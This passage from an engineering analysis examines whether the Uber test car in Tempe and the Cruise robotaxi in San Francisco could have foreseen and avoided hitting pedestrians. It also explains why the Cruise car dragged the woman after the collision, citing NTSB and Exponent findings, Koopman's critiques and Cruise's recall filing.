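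The car also didn't have to stop completely, because a crossing pedestrian keeps moving while the car slows and may be out of the way by the time it arrives. If another half second would have been enough for Herzberg to get clear, the car could have started braking as late as about 1.8 seconds before impact under the 2018 limits, or about 1.4 seconds before with the higher jerk limit. But slowing is enough only if the pedestrian keeps walking, and the car would still have to stop for someone who noticed it and froze.

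### Volvo's simulation and Uber's

The XC90's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands.

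Volvo simulated what its own system would have done. It created 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing, varying her walking speed and angle slightly based on the video. The system recognized that she was on a collision course when the car was 50 meters away. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions because slowing down gave her time to pass. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

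The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Herzberg seems to have crossed in roughly that way, but assuming perfect sensing at night is optimistic. The car was also at the limit of what Volvo said the system could do, since its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its product would have worked.

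Physical tests support the general result. In the United Kingdom, Thatcham Research drove a standard car of the same model and year at a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating program, a related Volvo avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph.

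The factory system succeeded with a much simpler prediction task than Uber's. It had to determine whether something was moving into the car's path, without first predicting which lane the object would follow. As a backup, it could compensate for some errors in Uber's behavior model but not correct them.

Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the company, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 meters away, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, well ahead of the deadline for braking.

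Uber had by then made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and had added midblock crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians. But the new version also included other changes, so the result can't show how much either of these contributed. Other improvements may explain why the software classified the pedestrian correctly sooner. The result also comes from Uber's own account of a test on a scene it had studied for months.

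### Was midblock crossing known?

Federal statistics had shown the danger for years. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2018), drivers killed 5,987 pedestrians in the United States in 2016. Of those deaths, 72 percent occurred away from intersections and 18 percent at them, and three-quarters occurred in the dark. Arizona had 2.74 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 1.85 nationally.

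That edition came out in the month of the crash, but its findings were not new. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* for 2014 had put the share of pedestrian deaths away from intersections at 71 percent. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* reported that pedestrian deaths rose 25 percent from 2010 to 2015, while all traffic deaths rose about 6 percent. *Study highlights rising pedestrian deaths, points toward solutions*, from the insurer-funded IIHS, found that the increase up to 2016 was mostly in urban and suburban areas, on busy main roads, away from intersections and in the dark. Those conditions largely match North Mill Avenue at 10 p.m., where and when the Tempe crash happened.

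"Away from intersections" covers more than midblock crossing. It can include someone walking along the shoulder, standing next to a broken-down car or using a marked crosswalk in the middle of a block. The share of deaths also doesn't measure how often people cross midblock safely. Still, even a much smaller share would have been enough reason to plan for midblock crossing. The problem persisted after the crash, and NHTSA's *Pedestrians* for 2020 reports 6,516 deaths.

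There were also hints at the site that people might cross there. The median had an X-shaped area of red brick that looked like a footpath, although it did not connect to a crosswalk. The nearest crosswalks were 116 meters to the north and more than 800 meters to the south. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing. They were a legal reason to expect fewer people to cross, but they also suggest that the city thought some people would. After the crash, Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and added more signs.

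Other local evidence was more reassuring. The NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years on the stretch between the nearby overpass and the next intersection, so someone who looked only at crash records would not have marked it as dangerous. In a one-day count there in June 2018, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, and a nearby concert had probably raised the numbers.

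The best evidence of what Uber knew about jaywalkers comes from its own operations. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. If they had met someone crossing midblock on only one run in a thousand, they would have had about 50 such encounters. The operator in the crash and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the situations Uber trained its operators to handle, and the training included motorized dummies on a closed course.

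The training shows that Uber expected its cars to meet people crossing midblock, but not that the engineers responsible for prediction knew how the software would treat a person whose classification kept changing. Traffic death statistics could not have revealed that more specific problem. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in automated mode, but none in which a car struck a pedestrian.

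The NTSB also said that Uber had already planned some changes to its software and operations before the crash, but didn't specify which. If keeping the tracking history was one of them, Uber had recognized at least part of the weakness before the crash. If not, the argument that Uber could have foreseen the problem depends on the behavior being familiar and on the reasonable expectation that a developer would check how the software handled it.

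### Did the data show her path in time?

Methods for representing a person crossing the road were available in 2018, and they did not require a model of why people jaywalk. Uber's software could project a recognized pedestrian's path from their velocity, and researchers for the U.S. Department of Transportation had simulated collisions between vehicles and pedestrians using basic equations of motion and crash data from 2011 and 2012.

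The NTSB's measurements of the road can be used to check what a simple prediction would have shown. When the radar detected Herzberg, she was about 3 meters from the median curb. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 meters from the curb. She had therefore crossed about 3 meters in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 meters per second.

If the software had extended that movement for another 3.9 seconds, it would have placed her about 13 meters from the median curb when the car arrived, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 meters. Even an error of half a meter in the distance she had walked would have left the prediction inside the lane.

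This calculation uses rounded positions that investigators worked out afterward, and the software would have had to recognize all the detections as one object. The lidar's track also began 0.4 seconds after the radar's first detection. Even so, 1.8 seconds remained before the braking deadline, so the software could have waited for much more tracking data before it reacted. Herzberg's path was relatively easy to predict because she did not turn suddenly or dash into the road.

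The weak camera images do not change this answer much, because the lidar and radar did not depend on streetlights and both had detected the pedestrian more than 5 seconds before impact. The software's problem was classifying her correctly.

### Would the response have caused too many false alarms?

If the car had predicted the crossing 3.9 seconds ahead, when it was about 74 meters away, steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. A passenger would notice braking at that rate, but it is far from an emergency stop. The car could also have slowed a little at first and braked harder once the prediction became more certain.

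The drawback of slowing for pedestrians who might enter the car's lane depends on how often the car would slow for people who were never going to. Herzberg was already in the road and moving toward the car, which is a much stronger sign that someone will enter the lane than standing on the sidewalk. A car that slowed on this basis would sometimes do so for people who intended to stop in the left lane and let it pass, but a human driver would probably slow for them too. Arizona law required pedestrians to yield in such a place, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on the road.

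After the crash, Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake to make an impact less severe. The company told the NTSB that false detections had not caused any increase in hard braking. That evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car needs roughly three times as much distance to stop from 45 mph as from 25 mph, so it must act on objects that are farther away and harder to classify.

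Uber therefore had good reason to worry about false alarms in emergency braking at 45 mph, but less reason to leave out a gentler, earlier response to someone walking across the road. On the available evidence, pedestrians were known to cross midblock, software of the time could represent that behavior, and the data showed Herzberg's path early enough to act on. A gentle early response would have avoided or softened the collision, probably without an unacceptable number of false alarms, although the judgment about false alarms is the least certain.

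### The operator, the test program and the pedestrian

The NTSB had strong evidence for naming the distracted operator as the probable cause, even though the software could have predicted the crossing. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone. About 6 seconds before impact, she looked down there again for roughly 5 seconds.

An attentive operator could have seen Herzberg. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly toward the site could see a colleague standing in the road with a bicycle from 194 meters away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

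That estimate may be slightly strict. The NTSB seems to have required full braking to start about 2.1 seconds before impact because the car would take 2.1 seconds to stop. But the car would have slowed as it braked, stopping within about 22 meters, a distance it would have covered in 1.1 seconds at its original speed. The operator therefore probably had about a second longer to start braking than the NTSB allowed. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

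Uber's defenders can also point out that this was a test car. Developers test a system on the road partly to find situations it can't handle, and an operator is there because the software will sometimes fail. The NTSB agreed that errors were to be expected in a system under development, but concluded that the danger from them depended on the other safeguards. Uber had weakened those safeguards by switching off Volvo's automatic braking and, a few months before the crash, reducing the crew from two operators to one.

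Relying on one operator's attention to protect pedestrians was a poor way to cover a known gap. Research on automation has repeatedly found that people are bad at watching for rare failures and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. None of this excuses the operator for watching a television show.

Herzberg's actions also contributed to the crash. She crossed illegally in front of an approaching car whose headlights she could have seen, and her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment. The NTSB thought the drug might have affected her perception or judgment. But impaired pedestrians are part of ordinary traffic. NHTSA estimated that a third of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2016 involved a pedestrian whose blood alcohol was at or above the legal driving limit. Impairment may explain why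 Herzberg stepped in front of the car, but once she was walking, her path was no harder to predict than a sober person's.

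## Could the Cruise car have foreseen that a struck pedestrian would enter its lane?

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. The light turned green, and both cars set off across Market Street. About two seconds later, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her and carried her forward. She then fell into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car stopped for an instant and then dragged her about 20 feet, which was a separate failure.

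Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which never settled on a classification for Herzberg, Cruise's software classified the woman correctly and tracked her for more than half a minute. Almost five seconds before the car reached her, the software's forecasts for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. But the software compared those forecasts only with its own car's path. It did not check whether two other road users would hit each other or predict that a person who had been hit might end up in the car's lane.

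### Two reports that Cruise paid for

Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise's side. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. The report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix. Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and it did not assess whether the cars were safe.

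The law firm's clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. Exponent and Cruise both said that Cruise had retained Exponent, although the insurance news site Carrier Management (2024) said GM had commissioned the analysis. Exponent's engineers inspected the car, reviewed its recorded data frame by frame and questioned Cruise's engineers. They relied on material from Cruise, could not guarantee its accuracy, and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

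Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's analysis before publishing it, to protect confidential business information. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the redactions hide even the number of cameras on the car, and described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Cruise also removed most of the description of its prediction software and the data behind the stopping calculations, which matter more for judging the crash.

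In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) advised readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. By that reasoning, Exponent's findings against Cruise deserve more weight than those in its favor.

### The last 38 seconds

Both cars were heading south, with the Cruise car in the right lane and the Nissan in the left lane, next to oncoming traffic. The woman was walking east from the southwest corner, so she crossed the Cruise car's lane first. The times below come from Exponent, partly as Koopman assembled them from different parts of its analysis:

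| Seconds before contact | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 | Slowing for the red light | The software starts tracking the woman as a pedestrian |
| 7.9 | 5.5 mph | She enters the crosswalk |
| 7.7 | About 6 mph | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane |
| 5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the car's lane |
| 4.8 | About 15 mph | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision |
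| 4.7 | 15.0 mph | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 2.0 | About 17.6 mph | The software drops her track |
| 1.17 | 17.9 mph | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of contact |
| 0.41 | About 19 mph | The software predicts an imminent collision |
| 0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
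| 0 | 18.6 mph | The car hits her |

The car gained 8 mph while the woman was in its lane because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was right. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was still at least 15 meters short of the crosswalk when she left the lane. But accelerating used up distance and time that the car needed a few seconds later.

She probably stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. In the video she does not seem to look toward the Nissan, and she waves or signals, possibly at the oncoming cars. Just after she stopped, the Cruise car shifted slightly to the right within its lane, which Koopman thinks may have been a response to her, but it kept accelerating.

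After the impact, the woman was on the Nissan's hood and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds. The Nissan swerved left across the centerline and then right, toward the Cruise car's lane, and she came off while it was moving right. Exponent wrote in its summary that the Nissan's brake lights came on 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, but in its detailed reconstruction that they came on 0.1 seconds after she separated from it. If the summary were right, the Cruise car would have had a warning from the brake lights almost two seconds earlier.

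Accounts also differ on how she reached the road. In Exponent's reconstruction, she landed face down in the lane before the Cruise car hit her. A staff member who monitored Cruise's cars remotely recalled seeing her flung onto the Cruise car's hood, and Koopman accepts that she was at least partly on it.

### Collisions between two other road users

Cruise's prediction software was a neural network that used the motion of tracked objects and the surrounding scene to forecast each object's path. The planner could then make the car yield or change course. Exponent found that the software considered whether the predicted path of the Nissan or the woman was likely to conflict with the car's, but not whether the Nissan might hit the woman.

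Three collisions were possible: the Cruise car with the Nissan, the Cruise car with the woman, and the Nissan with the woman. The software checked only the first two. Skipping collisions between other road users saves computation, since 30 nearby road users form 435 pairs with each other and only 30 with the car. But the saving is small for a computer that already processes data from several cameras and lidars, and most of the 435 pairs are too far apart to matter.

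A bigger difficulty is that forecast paths overlap all the time without anyone being hurt, because drivers brake and pedestrians hurry or wait. Forecasting road users jointly doesn't necessarily solve this, since joint models tend to give collisions little weight. Because of the redactions, it isn't clear whether Cruise's network forecast road users jointly or separately.

The second part of the gap began when the Nissan hit the woman. Her movement then depended on the Nissan's speed and steering, so the usual forecast for a pedestrian no longer applied. At the moment of impact, the software still predicted that neither she nor the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's path. It stopped tracking her less than a second later and classified her only intermittently after that. When it braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object in front of the car. Koopman argues that software should not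 "forget" a person who has just been hit a few feet away, even if the sensors have trouble following her.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In ISO 21448's terms, the problem was therefore a functional insufficiency. At least the missing check between the Nissan and the woman was probably an insufficiency of specification, because the software already had forecasts for both.

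### How much time did the car have to stop?

When the woman landed in its lane, the Cruise car was moving at 18.4 mph (8.2 meters per second) and was 6.55 meters from the point of contact. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 8.2² / (2 × 7) = 4.8 meters, and braking at 8 m/s² in 4.2 meters. That left roughly 2 meters, or 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, for the software to detect her and command braking and for the brakes to engage.

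Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. That figure accounts for the delay in the brakes, but she landed 0.78 seconds before contact, so the software would have had no time to recognize what had happened. Koopman is right that stopping was physically possible, but in practice the software would have had to begin reacting before she reached the lane.

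The software first commanded braking 0.53 seconds after she landed. The programmer Dan Luu, who published notes on the reports, found this surprisingly slow, but a retired industry executive told him it was not surprising. If the software had commanded braking after 0.25 seconds and the brakes had taken another 0.2 seconds to respond, braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed somewhat, to about 12 mph. Exponent noted that braking after the deadline could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

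The braking deadline came 0.4 seconds after the woman separated from the Nissan, 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, and 3.9 seconds after she stopped in traffic, so responding to an earlier sign would have given the software more time.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The 2.1 seconds available were about four times as long as the software later took to brake for an object in its lane. Exponent may have assumed a slower or weaker reaction, but it does not explain this in the published text.

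### Would a human driver have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Such a driver might have missed the Nissan's impact because of glare or the post beside the windshield, or might not have expected her to end up in the next lane. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and Exponent also considered a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Together these come to at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.

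If Exponent simply added the two times, its deadline was a little too strict, because a car covers less ground while it brakes. The NTSB may have been too strict with the operator in Tempe for the same reason. By Exponent's deadline, a driver who began braking within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact could have stopped. The fastest drivers in the typical range would barely have managed this, and most drivers would not have.

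A driver who reacted only when the woman landed in the lane would have hit her before touching the brakes, because even someone expecting a hazard takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond.

All of these starting points come after the Nissan had hit her. A careful driver might already have slowed down for someone standing in the middle of the road. Koopman also complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard, accepting a computer's confidence as a reason to accelerate toward a pedestrian but judging the late braking by human reaction times. An operator can't fairly claim credit for fast reactions in general and then be excused whenever a human would have been too slow. Still, the comparison with a human driver matters to whether the crash was preventable, because regulators use a careful human driver as a benchmark.

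### The dispute over foreseeability

Regulators raised the question within a day of the crash. On the morning of October 3, NHTSA asked Cruise what path its software had predicted for the pedestrian, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) discussed the crash with the company a few hours later. After that meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that the regulators seemed "a little unrealistic" if they expected the car to predict a hit-and-run and brake for it, according to messages Luu transcribed. The colleague said the DMV tended to ask "insane hypotheticals," and the lawyer agreed. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case."

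These were a lawyer, a government-affairs executive and a chief executive defending their company, so their remarks are weak evidence of what engineers could have predicted. But their argument has some force, because few designers would have written down this sequence before it happened. The Nissan's driver had to keep going toward a visible pedestrian, the woman had to stay on the car for more than a second, and the Nissan had to turn right at the moment she came off.

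Cruise also said that this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. That would support the claim that its own experience had given it little warning. However, Koopman's blog Safe Autonomy describes a crash in San Francisco on August 26, 2023, in which a Cruise car hit a pedestrian at 1.4 mph and an ambulance took the person away. That pedestrian had stepped off the curb in front of the car, so the crash did not warn Cruise that a struck pedestrian might enter its car's lane, but it casts doubt on the company's claim that the later injury was the first.

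Koopman accepts part of Cruise's argument. He wrote on Safe Autonomy in October 2023 that expecting the car to predict the path of a struck pedestrian "is asking a lot." He thinks the car should have stopped for that reason. A driver should not pass at speed when a collision is about to happen in the next lane and nobody can tell where the struck person will go.

In his later paper, Koopman adds that the woman could have entered the Cruise car's lane in a much more ordinary way. If she had noticed the Nissan coming, she might have run back toward the sidewalk. A designer who had planned for a stranded pedestrian to turn back would have had a reason to slow the car, even without imagining that another car might throw her into its lane.

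Koopman also cites California's rule that drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk must take due care and reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary to safeguard the pedestrian. He considers the car's acceleration inconsistent with this rule. A defender of Cruise could answer that the rule allows alternatives to slowing, that the woman had already left the lane, and that the car moved slightly away from her. The San Francisco police cited the woman and the Nissan's driver, and found the driver most at fault.

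Exponent's analysis, which Cruise paid for, is closer to Koopman's view on this point than Cruise's staff were. It lists the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor, though it does not say that the designers should have foreseen the whole chain of events.

### Predicting that the Nissan would hit her

The answers to the four questions differ for three things the software might have done: predict the first collision, predict where the woman would be thrown, or slow down because she was stranded.

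Drivers know that a car may hit a person standing in its lane. Software could represent this possibility by comparing two forecast paths, and the Cruise car had both forecasts 4.8 seconds before it reached the woman. The answer to the first three questions is therefore yes.

The question about false alarms is harder, because a car that braked hard whenever a pedestrian's forecast path crossed another car's would stop constantly in a busy downtown. But the evidence that the Nissan would hit her became much stronger as it approached. At 21.7 mph, or 9.7 meters per second, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 6.7 meters to stop. The Nissan was that close about 0.7 seconds before it hit her, and its driver had not begun to brake. From then on, she could avoid being hit only if she moved or the Nissan steered around her.

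Software that waited for this sign would still have had about 2.8 seconds before the Cruise car's braking deadline. Such situations are rare enough that braking for them would probably cause few needless stops. The calculation depends on measuring the other car's speed well, but the Cruise car was already estimating that speed, and Exponent took its figure of 21.7 mph from that estimate. Predicting the first collision was therefore feasible, provided the software reacted gently to early signs and firmly only to late ones.

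### Predicting where she would be thrown

It was well known before the crash that a car can throw a pedestrian some distance. But when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, no software could have reliably predicted her path. Whether she would land in the Cruise car's lane depended on how the Nissan's driver steered over the next two seconds, and Exponent could not determine how fast she was thrown even with the recordings. By the time she separated from the Nissan, only 0.4 seconds remained before the braking deadline.

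Software could have represented her position more loosely, though. It could have kept an area around the Nissan where she might be, including part of the next lane, rather than a path, and widened that area as time passed. The area would have remained when the sensors lost her. The car would first have had to recognize the impact, but the data strongly suggested one, because a pedestrian who had been moving at walking pace was suddenly in the same place as a car doing more than 20 mph.

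Braking as soon as someone nearby is hit would rarely cause an unnecessary stop, because a driver may cover hundreds of thousands of miles without seeing such a collision. The main risks are that the software wrongly detects an impact, for example when someone leans against a moving vehicle in slow traffic, or that a car behind fails to stop. It's uncertain whether the systems of 2023 could have detected a real impact reliably. The retired executive who spoke to Luu thought most or perhaps all automated cars lacked the "scene understanding" needed to do so. On the evidence, the car could not have predicted exactly how the pedestrian would be thrown, but it may have been able to respond cautiously to the impact.

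### Slowing down for someone stranded in traffic

Drivers know that a person who has stopped between moving lanes may go forward, stay put or turn back. The software had correctly classified the woman and registered her position and speed, and she remained in clear view. Without predicting a collision, a simple rule could have limited the car's speed near any pedestrian standing in a traffic lane.

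When the woman stopped, the car was traveling at 15 mph and was about 36 meters from where it would later hit her. The recorded speeds suggest that if it had held that speed, it would have been about 10 meters away when she landed. Once braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed 3.2 meters to stop. With the same 0.53-second reaction and 0.2 seconds for the brakes, it would have stopped about 2 meters short of her.

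If the car had slowed gently to 10 mph, it would have been about 17 meters and almost four seconds away from her when she landed. Both estimates assume that she would have ended up in the same place and that the software would have detected her about as quickly as it did. The second leaves much more room for error.

Neither response would have required hard braking, so a false alarm would have done little harm. Slowing to 10 mph would have delayed the taxi by a few seconds. There is no public figure for how often Cruise's cars passed people standing in a traffic lane, but such people are much less common than people waiting at the curb. Even if a car met ten a day, it would lose about a minute at most. Of the three things the software might have done, slowing for the stranded pedestrian is the only one for which the answer to all four questions is a fairly confident yes.

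## Why did the Cruise car drive on with a person underneath it?

After hitting the woman whom the Nissan had thrown into its lane, the Cruise car braked to a stop with her underneath it. One-twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The software had recorded the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to clear the lane. A map error then kept it from identifying that it was already in a suitable place to stop.

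### Nine seconds

The times below come from Exponent's analysis and count from the moment of contact:

| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her, and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to move again |
| 3.8 | Traction control, which limits wheelspin, activates |
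| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car reached 7.7 mph in the seven seconds between the two stops. According to Koopman's reconstruction, after the second stop the woman was under the rear of the car, with her legs sticking out on the left and a tire on at least one of them.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

The car's collision detection software determined what the car would do after a crash. It registered a collision when sensor readings exceeded a threshold. It then estimated how severe the collision was, partly from what the car had hit and where on the car the contact was, and selected a way of stopping based on that estimate.

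For this purpose, the subsystem sorted objects into only two groups. The first was motor vehicles and other large objects, and the second was vulnerable road users (people outside a car, such as pedestrians and cyclists). It put anything unidentified in the second group. According to Exponent, the software's trouble recognizing the woman as a pedestrian therefore did not affect what the car did after hitting her.

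The estimated point of contact did matter. The subsystem chose between front, rear, left and right using the object's tracked position just before the impact. That position came from lidar, and the woman was low on the road and very close to the bumper, where the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view. Only one raised leg, bent up and out toward the next lane, was still in view. The software had too few consistent detections to locate her properly, and it used a position beside the car.

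A car's hood can hide a person on the road from its lidar in a fraction of a second. For example, if a lidar is 1.9 meters above the road and 1.8 meters behind the front of the car, and the front edge of the hood is 0.9 meters high, the hood blocks the lidar's view of roughly the first 1.6 meters of road ahead of the bumper. At 18.6 mph, the car covers that distance in about 0.2 seconds. The Cruise car had more than one lidar, so its blind area would have had a different shape, but any tracker that depends on the last moments before contact has this problem.

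Another part of the software had detected occupied space directly in front of the car, which made the car begin to brake and steer a quarter of a second before contact. The subsystem that recorded the collision nevertheless logged it as a side impact.

### From the label to the pullover

After a frontal collision with a vulnerable road user, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. The software ranked a side collision as less severe and responded with an "outermost lane stop," in which the car moved to the lane nearest the curb before stopping. This makes some sense if a cyclist has scraped along the rear door, because the cyclist is probably beside or behind the car and driving forward a few meters may do no further harm. But if the person is in front of the car or under it, driving forward is among the most dangerous responses.

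Even with the wrong label, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane to its right, behind a row of flexible posts. But the map misidentified the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and searched for another.

Exponent named the mistaken side-impact label as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. By Exponent's account, the car apparently would not have moved if either the label or the map had been right. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that a system for moving a car after a crash must tolerate them.

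### What finally stopped the car

The software could have kept driving for up to 100 feet, or a full block, while looking for a place to pull over. It stopped after about 20 feet because the woman's body was interfering with the wheels, not because it had recognized a person.

The left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024) quotes the law firm Quinn Emanuel's explanation that the car's diagnostics mistook this for a failed wheel-speed sensor. The firm described the wheel as spinning on top of the woman's leg. Readers of the article pointed out that the Chevrolet Bolt, on which the car was based, has front-wheel drive, so her leg may instead have slowed or stopped the rear wheel.

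Exponent described the result as an immediate stop. Koopman notes that this fault level in Cruise's own scheme called for slowing down gradually, and the car took three seconds to stop. Braking at 7 m/s² would normally have stopped it in half a second from 7.7 mph, its highest speed during the pullover. The software had no reason to brake that hard because it had diagnosed a bad sensor instead of recognizing that a person was under the car.

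### Evidence that the software did not combine

Before the car moved off again, its systems had already registered several signs that someone might be underneath:

- The software had tracked a pedestrian nearby for more than half a minute and had last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact.
- It had detected something directly in front of the car and braked for it.
- It had detected a collision with an object that it treated as a vulnerable road user.
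- The anti-lock brakes had activated as the front wheel ran over her.
- The wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs, and continued to show them until the final stop.

The software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs while she was under the car but never classified or tracked them. Once the car was moving, traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion.

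Most of these signs have an innocent explanation on their own. Anti-lock brakes also activate on a slippery manhole cover, and legs next to a car may belong to a bystander. Together, the signs are much stronger evidence. Suppose that after a collision with a small object there is a 5 percent chance that someone is under the car, and that three further signs are each ten times as likely if someone is there. If the signs are independent, the odds shift from 19 to 1 against to about 53 to 1 in favor, a probability of 98 percent. Real signs are partly related, so the true probability would be lower, but even a much lower one would have justified staying stopped.

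The Autopian compared the failure to a lack of object permanence, the understanding babies develop that things still exist when they are out of sight. Software could have a simple version of this by treating a pedestrian it loses track of near the car as still there until the sensors find her elsewhere or a person confirms the area is clear.

### Why the car was designed to pull over

A car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the street, and another vehicle may hit it. California therefore requires driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when they should not continue the trip. Cruise designed the pullover to let a car reach that state away from moving traffic. Koopman cautions that, despite the name, a stable stop doesn't necessarily carry the least possible risk.

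Koopman suggests that public criticism may also have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. They had obstructed emergency responders in San Francisco, and in August 2023 a long line of them stopped and clogged streets in the North Beach neighborhood. The dates only partly support his conjecture. Cruise's recall covers software released from October 2021 onward, so the collision subsystem was in use almost two years before the North Beach jam. Earlier complaints may have influenced the design, but the ordinary risk of a rear-end crash would have been reason enough for it.

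### Why remote assistance came too late

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona who could see a car's data and advise it, but they did not watch each car continuously. The car contacted them after the collision, and by Koopman's timeline they were connected within five seconds of the collision. By then the car had been moving for up to three seconds. One operator recalled that it "was already pulling over to the side."

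A remote operator who connected at five seconds and took another two or three to understand the scene could not have done much, because the wheel mismatch triggered the final stop at 5.8 seconds. The operators' video was also apparently slightly delayed. Cruise told regulators that remote staff gave their input only after the final stop. The design did not require the car to wait for them before moving.

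If the car had waited, the remote staff would probably have kept it where it was. The operator who recalled seeing the woman on the hood also said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Emergency responders were on the scene eight minutes after the crash and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff not to move it. A bystander had called 911, and there is no sign that Cruise had contacted the responders.

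### Recall 23E-086

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and ordered the car to pull over. This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. The explanation comes from the report's description of the defect; the field for the cause contains only "NR," for "not reported." Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems in November 2023.

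Cruise's remedy was "an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem." Cruise wrote that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident." In the filing, Cruise didn't mention the map error or explain how the update works. If the update only made the software better at distinguishing front from side, the car would still depend on a position estimated when the lidar has its poorest view. Keeping the car still whenever that position is uncertain would be a more general solution.

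Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a fuller version of the filing, estimates that with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Over the roughly five million miles Cruise's cars had driven, the chance of at least one such collision would have been about 39 percent at the higher rate and 5 percent at the lower one. These collisions would therefore be rare for any one car, but a fleet driving 100 million miles a year could expect between one and ten of them annually.

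Cruise reached this estimate more than three weeks after the crash. On October 3, its engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of people underneath a car. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet and kept the cars on the road.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behavior and the company's failure to disclose the pullover at their first meeting. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025.

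### The Zoox robotaxi and the fallen scooter rider

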